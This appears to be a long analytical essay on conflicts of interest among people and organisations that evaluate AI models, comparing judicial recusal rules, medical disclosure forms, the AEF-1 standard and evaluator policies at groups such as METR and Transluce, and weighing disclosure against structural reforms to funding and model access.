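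The committee replied that being a customer of a utility in the case did not disqualify a judge, but that belonging to a court-recognised class that was a party would. No court had yet recognised this class, so the four judges returned and restored their votes. This distinction is useful for AI too. An evaluator who merely uses a chatbot is like the utility customer, but one who has joined a lawsuit against its developer is a party to a dispute with the company she is judging.

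Strict rules on ownership had already left the same court short of eligible judges. In a dissent from the Fifth Circuit's *Frank J. Hall, et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Respondent* (1983), Clark reported that nine of the court's thirteen active judges had disqualified themselves from a gas case. The court had set up a special "Gas Panel" of judges whose property would not regularly cause conflicts, and at one stage only three remained eligible. Clark considered even four unacceptably few to review such important decisions.

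One judge on that court thought distinguishing owners from customers made little economic sense. The judge observed that a ruling on whether suppliers could pass higher rates on to consumers might affect the panel members who bought gas as much as a colleague whose spouse "owns a little production". Courts therefore allow judges who are customers to sit partly because of the form of their interest.

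### Applying the test to people who use AI

The Alabama Judicial Inquiry Commission (1991), which advises the state's judges on ethics, showed how a judge can apply the "other interest" test. A judge had asked about a lawsuit that accused a gas company of overcharging. He had bought gas from the company for his law office for 14 years and now bought it for his home. The commission told him to consider what he would gain if the plaintiffs won, whether that gain might lead a reasonable person to question his impartiality, and how remote and how large the benefit was. Leaving the class of plaintiffs would not solve the problem, because he would still benefit from any lower rates. If the benefit was substantial, he could continue only if he disclosed it and all the parties and their lawyers consented in writing.

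In a later opinion, the Alabama Judicial Inquiry Commission (1995) told a judge who was a utility customer to count any loss as well as any benefit. Losses matter more with AI than with utilities, because someone who rules against an AI product may lose the use of it.

Suppose an evaluator pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to plan holidays and tidy up her emails. If the developer withdrew the model after her report, she could switch to a competitor. Her report would probably be only one of several things the developer or a regulator considered. Her possible loss is small and uncertain, so under this test she could carry on with the evaluation.

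A second evaluator has built two years' worth of testing software around one model. The model saves her ten hours a week, and the best substitute would save her eight, so her lasting loss if the model disappeared would be a modest two hours a week. But if she also had to spend three months rewriting the software, most people would call her interest substantial.

The test also requires that her decision could affect that interest. If she found that the model had crossed the developer's threshold for stopping deployment, she might lose access within days. Warriner's refund, by contrast, depended on a separate decision by a state commission. She could reasonably leave the threshold decision to a colleague and continue with routine benchmarks.

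The courts in Virginia and New Mexico could use a judge's utility bills to estimate his benefit, but the price of an AI subscription is a poor measure of what its user would lose without it.

### When everyone has the same stake

Defenders of ordinary use have a second legal argument, which applies even if a customer's interest is substantial. Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict may hear a case if nobody without one can. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980) concerned judges' pay, an interest that all federal judges shared.

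Congress had blocked or reduced cost-of-living increases for senior officials, including judges, in four consecutive years. Thirteen federal trial judges sued under the constitutional clause that forbids Congress to reduce a sitting judge's pay. The first case went to a judge who had taken office too late to belong to either of the groups the thirteen were suing for. The Supreme Court nonetheless accepted that he, like all the justices, had an interest in the outcome.

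Both sides agreed that the justices could hear the appeal, but the Court examined the question anyway because it was so sensitive. It traced the rule to a 1430 decision that let the Chancellor of Oxford judge a case in which he was a party because there was no provision for a substitute. It also quoted the jurist Frederick Pollock, who wrote that such a judge "not only may but must" decide. The Court found that Congress had assumed when it passed § 455 that another judge would replace a disqualified one. If every judge withdrew, the people who brought the case would lose access to the fair court that the statute was meant to guarantee them.

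The justices then ruled for the judges on two of the four years and for the government on the other two. They were willing to rule against their own pay, but the result cannot show whether self-interest influenced their rulings for the judges. The government also accepted the rule in a later dispute over judges' pay, when Solicitor General Waxman argued in *Reply Brief for the United States* that only the Supreme Court could consider the government's request to abandon an earlier precedent.

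The rule fits AI evaluation fairly well if nearly everyone competent to test a model also uses models at work. It does not excuse an evaluator who owns shares in the developer, because a colleague without shares can replace her. It also doesn't automatically excuse someone who depends on the model being tested. The evaluation group might have another specialist who mostly uses a competitor's product, and it would have to look for one before claiming it had no choice.

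Appealing to necessity also doesn't remove the conflict. The justices in *Will* acknowledged their interest and heard the case because the alternative was worse. Anyone who defends AI evaluators on this ground concedes that using AI could bias them, and people who call ordinary use harmless may not want to accept that.

### Whether non-financial interests are conflicts at all

Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy study the influence of industry on health research. In their 2016 *PLoS Biology* article, *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, they objected to the growing habit of treating researchers' beliefs, experience and professional commitments as conflicts of interest. Researchers can't avoid having such interests the way they can refuse a company's money, and those interests help determine which questions they find worth asking.

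Bero and Grundy feared that a broader definition of conflict of interest would draw attention away from money, whose influence on research is better documented. It could also lead institutions to pry into people's private lives and exclude those with relevant experience, such as patients. They preferred to address non-financial interests in other ways, for example by having researchers reflect openly on their own perspectives and including people with different ones.

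Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth took the opposite view in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2018). They argued that there is no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts, and few practical differences. The two are often entangled. A scientist known for defending a theory may receive promotions and grants because of it, which can make it hard to say how much of her loyalty to the theory is financial.

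Thompson's definition supports the reply, because it counts recognition and favours to friends, as well as money, as secondary interests. Bero and Grundy are still persuasive about general familiarity with AI. An evaluator who has used chatbots for years has an informed point of view, and it would be odd to call that a conflict. Their argument is weaker when an evaluator depends on one product. Her dependence is more like a financial tie than a belief in that she could have chosen another product, she can at least roughly estimate what she would lose without this one, and the loss gives her a reason to favour a particular verdict.

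### ChatGPT users in the jury pool

In April 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sitting in Oakland, had to decide how much a prospective juror's views and habits should matter in a case about an AI company. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming they had betrayed the organisation's founding purpose as a nonprofit. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) called for nine jurors and no alternates. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would question the candidates first, and then each side's lawyers would have 15 to 20 minutes to ask questions.

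The prospective jurors in *Musk v. Altman* had filled out questionnaires beforehand, and many of them used AI at work or at home and generally found it useful, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) described an insurance underwriter who had started using ChatGPT instead of Google for general searches, and a research biologist who used AI to write code and emails. Other candidates feared that AI would destroy jobs. One nurse said AI had added to her workload because she had to double-check its reviews of medical records.

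Gonzalez Rogers dismissed one man for bias after he said he could not put aside his feelings about Musk. She refused requests from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, to dismiss three others. Courthouse News' *Jury selection commences in Musk-Altman feud* (2026) reported that Molo wanted to remove people who had called Musk "greedy, racist and homophobic" and a "world-class jerk" in their questionnaires. Reporters described no challenge based on anyone's use of AI.

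Each side could also remove up to five people without giving a reason, one more than the court's order had allowed. Molo used all five of his strikes. The Mendocino Voice counted four by OpenAI's lawyer, while Bloomberg Government reported that both sides used five. Because the strikes needed no explanation, some may have been related to AI use. Miller (2026) reported in *Nine jurors selected to determine liability in US Musk, OpenAI trial* that the nine people chosen included three nurses, a house painter and a bank employee.

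The court therefore gives some support to the view that using a product should not disqualify someone from judging its maker. If the judge had thought otherwise, she would have had to dismiss many of the prospective jurors. The stakes were high for OpenAI, because Musk wanted Altman removed and the company was planning a stock market flotation. The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May, which left it on course for what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said could be one of the largest flotations ever.

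But the jury was deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises, not whether ChatGPT was safe enough to stay on sale. A juror who liked the product had little reason to think a verdict for Musk would take it away. The verdict was also only advisory, so the judge could have departed from it.

Jury selection also depends heavily on people's own assurances. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* (2026) explained that the question was whether a juror could credibly set personal beliefs aside. In *Caperton*, Justice Kennedy thought a judge's sincere belief in his own fairness was not enough. The jurors at least had to convince someone who questioned them in person and could dismiss them. An evaluator who privately decides that her use of a model does not affect her has not faced that check.

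### Who would be left

If the Oakland court had removed everyone who used ChatGPT, the remaining group would have been smaller and rather different. It might still have included the nurse with the extra work, the people who feared for jobs and the man who questioned the whole industry's motives. People who avoid AI often have reasons for doing so. Some have criticised it publicly, and others work in occupations it threatens. A translator who has lost half her clients to a language model has more at stake in a ruling against its developer than most subscribers have in a ruling for it.

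The symmetry argument is a strong objection to any rule that removes only users. Such a rule would replace people who may be too lenient with people who may be too harsh, while giving the impression that it had removed bias. The Alabama commission's instruction to count losses as well as benefits supports this objection. An evaluator who would gain from a ban has an interest in the outcome, just as one who would lose from it does.

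The argument shows that non-users can have stakes, but not that users' stakes are harmless. If both groups are biased, an organisation might put some of each on a panel, or look for people with little stake either way. Many people who don't use a given model have nothing against it and prefer another one, or have never needed it.

The two groups are also unlikely to balance each other without some effort. People who test models for a living nearly always use them, and few evaluation teams include people who have lost work to AI, such as translators. Any leaning that users share would therefore tend to go uncorrected.

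### How an AI model differs from electricity

The utility cases support ordinary users of AI only where the stakes are similar. Warriner and Bratton had only a small change in price at stake, because their homes would have had electricity and gas whatever they decided. A verdict on an AI model can lead its developer to withdraw it, delay it or limit what it will do, so a user may lose the whole benefit of the product. For someone who depends on it, that benefit may be worth far more than $31 a year.

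Comparing AI users to gas customers overstates the users' conflict of interest in one respect. A household usually cannot choose another gas network, but someone who loses access to one chatbot can often switch to a competitor the same day. Switching is harder for an evaluator whose work requires a particular model, and it would not help her if her verdict led a regulator to restrict a whole class of models.

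AI companies can also treat customers differently. A regulated utility charges a judge the same rates as his neighbours, and Logan's argument about shared benefits relied on this equal treatment. But an AI developer can give an evaluator benefits that ordinary subscribers do not get, such as the free tokens METR has received. An evaluator who receives such benefits cannot say she is only one customer among millions, even if she has never let the gift affect her work.

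The last difference is that a language model can influence what its overseer writes, which the electricity supply could not do when Warriner wrote his opinion. A model may summarise the test results for an evaluator, propose an explanation for a worrying one and draft the paragraph that plays it down or stresses it. Peter Kyle's question to ChatGPT about AI adoption raised the same difficulty. An evaluator who drafts her report with the model under test is taking advice from the product she is judging. She can avoid that by writing the report herself or using a different developer's model, and can still use the model under test for everything else.

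## The case for disclosing interests and managing them

People who favour disclosure and management accept that most overseers will keep some stake in what they judge. They want each overseer to declare her interests, and someone else to judge how serious they are and restrict her role accordingly. A sentence in the published report may be enough for a small stake. A colleague might check her work if the stake is larger, and she would still have to withdraw for the largest stakes.

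Universities manage research conflicts this way. MIT (2017) states that proper management of a conflict "depends on full and prompt disclosure" and tells researchers to disclose when in doubt. A committee or an individual then advises the official in charge, so researchers do not judge their own conflicts. MIT also adds up everything a researcher receives from one company, including pay, equity and sponsored travel. A similar total would be useful in AI, where an evaluator might get conference travel, computing credits and a subscription from the same developer and think each too small to mention.

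Disclosing and managing interests suits AI because a developer's former employee may bring useful knowledge along with her old loyalties. A strict recusal rule would exclude her, and a rule that treated her old job as harmless would leave readers unaware of it. Under disclosure and management, she stays on the team and readers learn where she used to work.

Much depends on who manages the conflict. A small evaluation group with a deadline may badly want its conflicted specialist to carry on, just as government officials grant waivers to advisers they need. Thompson warns that management without independent oversight amounts to permission, which is a serious concern for organisations with a few dozen staff.

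### Medical journals and guideline panels

Medicine has the most developed rules of this kind. Many medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors list all support for the manuscript itself, with no time limit, and their other relationships over the previous 36 months. The form has separate entries for grants, consulting fees, patents, board positions and shares, among others. One entry covers equipment, materials, drugs, gifts and services, and an author who received free computing credits from an AI company would probably have to list them there. Editors and readers decide how much the answers matter, and completing the form is not an admission of bias.

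*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a manuscript. Journals look back because a consultant whose contract ended last month may still feel loyal to the client or hope for more work. The exact period is a convention, as the difference between 36 and 48 months suggests. But any fixed period spares authors from deciding whether an old relationship still affects them, which Thompson thinks people judge badly.

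The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have rules on both disclosure and participation for the heart specialists who write their treatment guidelines. Under these rules, a tie to a company matters if the company makes a drug or device that the guideline discusses, or a competing one. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with a tie to a competitor can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

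This is a compromise, and the recusal cases show its weakness. Justice Blackmun worried about the influence a conflicted judge has on colleagues before anyone votes, and an English court overturned a conviction because a conflicted clerk had merely been in the room. The cardiologists accept some of that risk in exchange for the member's knowledge. Their panels also hold a vote, from which they can exclude that member. An AI evaluation often has no vote, since the team drafts a report together and reaches its conclusions through many small choices about which tests to run and how to read the results. To borrow the rule, an evaluation group would first have to identify the decisions that matter most, such as the overall risk rating, and say who makes them.

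Under the cardiologists' treatment of competitors, few experienced AI evaluators would have nothing to declare. The leading developers sell similar general-purpose models, so a consultancy with one of them would be relevant to an evaluation of any other.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for people who test AI from outside. It published the standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. METR says it contributed to the standard. The organisations that apply AEF-1 therefore helped to write it, whereas the ICMJE's editors wrote their form for others to fill in.

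AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Under Section 2.2, the developer of the system under test must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations and follow it. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The disclosures cover equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

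Under AEF-1, control by the developer is the only one of these ties that disqualifies an evaluator. An evaluator with any of the others can still meet the standard by disclosing them. AEF-1 is therefore a fairly pure example of the disclosure approach, and it leaves the management of interests largely to each organisation's own policy under section 2.3.

In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum is stricter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It wants them to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and not to be owned or governed by those companies. It also wants companies to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to report where their conclusions differ. This is also a way to manage conflicts of interest, because a conflicted evaluator's leniency is easier to notice next to someone else's harsher report, but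 it works less well if all the evaluators share the same conflict.

### Two evaluators' policies

Transluce wrote a full policy, its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, to satisfy section 2.3. Everyone who carries out or oversees an evaluation meant to provide public accountability must report potential conflicts, including board members and contractors under staff supervision. Transluce may then take people off the evaluation or give their work extra scrutiny. It always removes anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it, directly or through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependent.

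Transluce's policy sets no threshold for a significant interest. It defines "direct equity" to exclude diversified funds, much as the statute for federal judges does, but the recusal clause does not use that term. Transluce therefore has to decide case by case whether, say, $5,000 of shares is significant. Apollo Research also relies on its own judgment about which financial interests disqualify its staff.

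One proposal for auditing frontier AI developers would instead vary the rule by role. Lead auditors could hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while other team members would have to disclose theirs. This puts the strictest rule on the people who sign the conclusions, and a limit of zero is easy to apply. But a junior member who owns shares could still choose which suspicious result to pursue. Since shares are easy to sell, an audit would probably lose little by extending the ban to the whole team.

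Transluce also applies its disclosure rules to its own income. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing directly from AI developers and, as of the policy's last update in November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations. It will disclose any it does and require the developer to do the same.

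METR, by contrast, refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. For its own staff, it commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing in the relevant reports any that remain. Transluce belongs to the same small field and has also worked on AEF-1, but it publishes a percentage instead of prohibiting such donations. Readers of Transluce's policy at least learn how large the conflict is, though they may conclude that disclosure is not enough to manage a percentage near 40.

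### An evaluator in job talks with Anthropic

METR had to apply its policy to an awkward case in November 2026, when it published its review of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR analysed company data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever.

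One member of the evaluation team was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but Bak-Coleman notes that it still answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. Both statements were accurate, because the question covered only current jobs and the evaluator did not work for Anthropic.

The law for US officials is much stricter. Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, a company's interests count as an official's own while she is negotiating for a job there, so she needs a waiver or an exemption to work on a matter that directly affects its finances. A job she hopes to get seems a greater temptation than one she has already left, because the benefit is still to come and she knows who can grant or refuse it.

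It is less clear which way job talks would push an evaluator in this review. A finding that Anthropic's research was accelerating might both attract investors and alarm regulators. A candidate might also try to impress a future employer by being rigorous. But she could avoid pressing a difficult question when interviewing people who might soon be her colleagues, and readers of the report could not detect that.

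METR's disclosure is a point in favour of its policy, since the checklist alone would have given readers the wrong impression. Readers would also want to know when the talks began, which parts of the review the evaluator worked on and who checked that work, so they could judge how much the talks mattered. These details matter more than usual because Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking much of the evidence. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster, and METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material.

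An evaluation group has fairly simple ways to manage a conflict like this. It could move the evaluator to another project once serious job talks begin, or ask the developer not to recruit from the team until the report is out. It could also raise pay to make leaving less attractive. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should help, though a nonprofit would still find it hard to match a large grant of shares.

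### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman published his criticism of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026, after people involved with the Forum sent him the standard in response to an earlier post. He complains that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, that about a third are to the authors' own work, and that it appears to ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest. He then illustrates the result with an invented case.

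A brother and sister start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother later gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluation group with money from his father's charity. While he evaluates the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave away. He also worries that he won't be invited to do more evaluations if his report is harsh. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

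Section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The brother would plainly break it if he kept quiet, so supporters of AEF-1 can fairly say that the standard covers him. But a general duty relies on people to recognise their own conflicts, which is why forms like the ICMJE's ask about particular relationships.

The employment question in the AEF-1 checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who resigned the week before could truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and appears as a contributor in its published safety documentation for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure"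 in a May 2026 report that evaluated OpenAI among others. That report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent employment.

Neither example shows that anyone's judgment suffered. Both men have made their past work public on their own websites, but a reader of the evaluation would have to look for it. This is the most convincing objection because the remedy is so easy. The Forum could replace "simultaneously" with a period of three or four years, as the journals have done, without anyone having to leave a project.

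The same question misses pending job offers and negotiations. METR's checklist answer was "No" even though an evaluator was in talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks anyway, which shows that a conscientious group can use the general duty to fill the gap. AEF-1 could add a question about current job discussions as easily as a look-back period. Because the temptation is greater during such discussions, it would do better to require recusal than disclosure alone.

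Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under test but does not mention its rivals. In principle, OpenAI could control a group that evaluates Anthropic and the group would still satisfy that section, though it would have to disclose any equity OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

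The Forum has closed part of this gap for embedded evaluators. Its September letter rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general, so a group under OpenAI's control could not work inside Anthropic. The letter probably does not cover a minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire. That investment gives Goodfire a reason to please one of OpenAI's competitors, so if Goodfire erred, it would more likely judge OpenAI too harshly than too leniently. The cardiologists' rule would let a person with this tie speak but not vote, but an organisation cannot abstain from its own report. OpenAI could manage the conflict by giving another of its assessors the final decision on any finding that affects competition with Anthropic.

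**Family, friends and colleagues.** The invented brother avoids the checklist's question about shares by giving them to his sister. Transluce's policy has the same gap, since its recusal clause extends only to a spouse or partner and dependents. US judges must also withdraw if certain close relatives are involved in a case, so there is precedent for adding siblings and parents who own or run the company. Friends are harder to define. SE Gyges argues that an accountant would generally be conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. METR says in general terms that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which gives readers little help with a particular report. A manager could instead ask staff privately whether they have a close relationship with anyone whose work they are judging, and reassign those who do without publishing the details.

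**Future access.** The invented brother fears that nobody will invite him back. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with this fear, and the same seems true of disclosure in general. Every outside evaluator who needs a developer's permission to examine a model has the same reason to worry, so every report would carry the same declaration. Disclosure also does not reduce the developer's power. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate, but an organisation that can only do its work with Anthropic's permission is arguably dependent already. Managing an individual evaluator's role cannot solve this, so some critics would rather change who grants access.

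The last objection is that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The father in the story has invested in the company and also pays for its evaluation. Transluce's figures on donations from AI employees partly answer this, but its policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave. The 38% would not include a former employee who still held millions of dollars in shares, or an outside investor. METR's ban also refers to employees. Bak-Coleman's first post was mainly about the funders of the Forum's members, and he considers their ties to the industry a more basic problem than the wording of any checklist.

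The Forum could address the objections about jobs, competitors and family by asking better questions, and could fix most of them in an afternoon. The objections about access and donors concern the position of whole organisations, which questions to their staff cannot change.

### Rules for public bodies

Governments have mostly adopted the same approach. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post in a series from an international network of public AI institutes, lists potential conflicts of interest among five things every evaluator should report at minimum. It recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the company that developed or deployed the system, so that readers can consider possible bias and decide whether they need further independent tests. The post also recommends disclosure in proportion to the system's risk, but evaluators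 face no penalty for ignoring its advice.

The Canadian post also covers a kind of reliance on AI that conflict-of-interest rules usually miss. Many evaluators use one language model to grade another's answers. The post recommends that they publish the grading model's prompt and version, and explain how far people checked its scores, because an automated grader can make systematic mistakes. The same information would also let a reader notice that a developer's own model had graded its answers.

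The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts to advise the European AI Office on general-purpose AI models. Members must publicly declare their interests and meet a stricter condition, independence from any provider of AI systems. The AI Office must set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators who test the models with the greatest potential for harm.

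The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The limit on affiliations manages conflicts without anyone having to judge each one. A company could have at most two employees on the panel, far short of a majority, but members from several companies might agree on matters that affect the whole industry.

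### Free access and personal use

Most of these rules deal with free access to models only indirectly, and none clearly covers an overseer's own everyday use of an AI product.

| Rule | Free model access | Personal use |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | Probably covered, as a gift or service | No specific entry |
| Cardiology guideline panels | Depends on whether it counts as a tie to the company | Not covered by the rule on company ties |
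| AEF-1 | No mention in the provisions on control and employment; the general duty to disclose may apply | The general duty might apply to heavy dependence |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Evaluators should be open about the nature of their access | Not mentioned |
| Transluce | Allowed, with disclosure in research that uses it | Not mentioned |
| METR | Disclosed on its website | Not mentioned in its short statement of policy |
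| Government of Canada | Probably part of the relationship to be disclosed | Not mentioned |
| EU scientific panel | Not mentioned in the AI Act's provisions on the panel | Not mentioned there |

Transluce has the most explicit rule on free access, but it leaves a gap. Transluce may accept computing credits that reduce the cost of an evaluation or related research, and it discloses them in the publications for which it used them. If a developer gave Transluce credits for one project, Transluce might later evaluate that developer in another project without using credits. Transluce promises to disclose "funding" from the developer with the second evaluation, but its policy defines funding as money, so it would disclose the credits only if it decided that they were relevant to a potential conflict. MIT adds up what one company provides, which would avoid the problem if the total included benefits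 in kind.

METR's disclosure of its free tokens goes further, because it covers some of the everyday use that the other policies leave out. But the statement is on a general page about the organisation, so someone who reads only one of METR's reports might not find it.

Medicine offers little precedent for a rule on personal use. Cardiologists regularly prescribe the drugs that their guidelines assess, and guideline panels regard this as experience. But a doctor's own convenience seldom depends on a particular drug, while an evaluator may rely on a model to do her job. The nearest rule in scientific publishing comes from the ICMJE, which asks authors to disclose whether and how they used AI tools to produce their work, mainly because people must take responsibility for what they publish. An evaluation group could adopt the same rule to show when the model under test had helped to write its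 own evaluation report.

Declarations of everyday use would be harder to make informative. If every member of a team wrote "uses Claude and ChatGPT at work", readers would learn almost nothing, and the manager would have no basis for treating one person differently from another. An evaluator who asks a chatbot for recipes would give the same answer as one who has spent two years building testing software around it. To distinguish them, the declaration would need more specific questions, such as which product each person would find hardest to replace and how long replacing it would take.

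## The case for changing who pays, who selects and who grants access

Even if everyone on an evaluation team sold their shares in the developer, declared their friendships and wrote the report without help from the model under test, their employer might still rely on that developer for income, its next assignment and access to unreleased models. People who want structural change think recusal doesn't address this problem, because the colleague who replaces a conflicted evaluator works for the same organisation and has the same reasons to keep the developer content. They want someone other than the company under review to choose evaluators, pay them and grant them access.

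### Payment, selection and access

Payment is the most familiar kind of dependence in other industries. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluation with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created securities paid agencies to rate them, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues see the same incentive wherever an AI company can shop around for its evaluator.

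Fees from other work for the same client can give an auditor a stronger incentive to be lenient than the audit fee does. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. By their account, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. An evaluator that also sold safety advice to an AI developer would be in a similar position, and might end up assessing its own advice.

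A developer that selects its own evaluator can influence the evaluation even when it pays nothing. A nonprofit that works for free still wants to be invited back, because its reputation and grants depend on doing important work. The developer can also pick an evaluator who already shares its outlook, which makes a mild report more likely even if nobody softens a finding. Recusal cannot prevent this, because every member of the evaluation team may be sincere.

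The developer also controls access to its models. Anyone can test a released model by buying an account, but only the company can give outsiders access to an unreleased one or to its internal records. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes the authority to design an evaluation from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider may be able to withdraw them. It also cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

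Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests without controlling these resources had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition, which requires that independent evaluators be able to keep working without risking their access. Their account of Kenya's AI Safety Institute is more informative. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, its staff wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no published record shows Kenya running the models. A government institute can therefore contribute a good deal to an evaluation and still be unable to repeat it alone.

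Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this shaped the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It let companies withdraw silently before they approved the use of their non-public information. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

 

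Omitting the claims is the least worrying of these choices, since a careful author would leave out a weak and marginal claim about anyone. Letting companies leave silently matters more, because readers cannot tell whether another company took part and left when it disliked what METR was finding. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But even a METR employee with no shares, friends or job prospects at any of these companies would have faced the same pressures.

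In a fundraising appeal, METR also listed free model access among its "conflicting incentives". METR could pay the list price instead, but it would still need permission to examine an unreleased model.

### Customers and partners as overseers

Government agencies can depend on developers too. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to all three branches of government, including the courts. Google priced its government package at 47 cents per agency.

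These prices weaken the comparison with judges who pay the same utility rates as their neighbours, since no ordinary business could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 a year. Officials do not personally receive the discount, but Chief Justice Taft thought that a mayor's responsibility for his village's finances could bias him, as could the fees he received himself. An agency may also become more dependent on the product during the discounted year, as its staff build it into their work.

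Recusing one official would achieve little if all her colleagues had the same tool. An agency could instead pay a normal price, keep a second supplier, and separate the people who buy AI from those who investigate its makers. There is no public evidence that the discounts changed any enforcement decision.

Accenture has a more direct commercial interest. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that it was working with Accenture on embedded evaluation, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the result as a full-service evaluation practice. The two companies had already announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and help clients adopt it. A harsh evaluation of Claude could therefore make Accenture's services harder to sell.

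Accenture's size is some protection, because it has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees more easily than a small nonprofit could. But much of its interest in Anthropic comes from selling Claude-based services to other customers. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop verification organisations from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A rule for Accenture would have to go further, because it would also need to address sales to companies that Accenture doesn't evaluate.

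### Who funds the evaluators

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs an appropriate source of funding. In his November 2026 post, Bak-Coleman mapped the links among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He repeatedly found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that help start evaluation groups, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluation groups. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has long been concerned about AI risk. He makes a few exceptions, including the Center for Democracy & Technology.

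Staff also move between evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. He signed the Forum's open letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These moves spread expertise through a young field, but they also mean a second evaluator may be less independent of the first than it appears.

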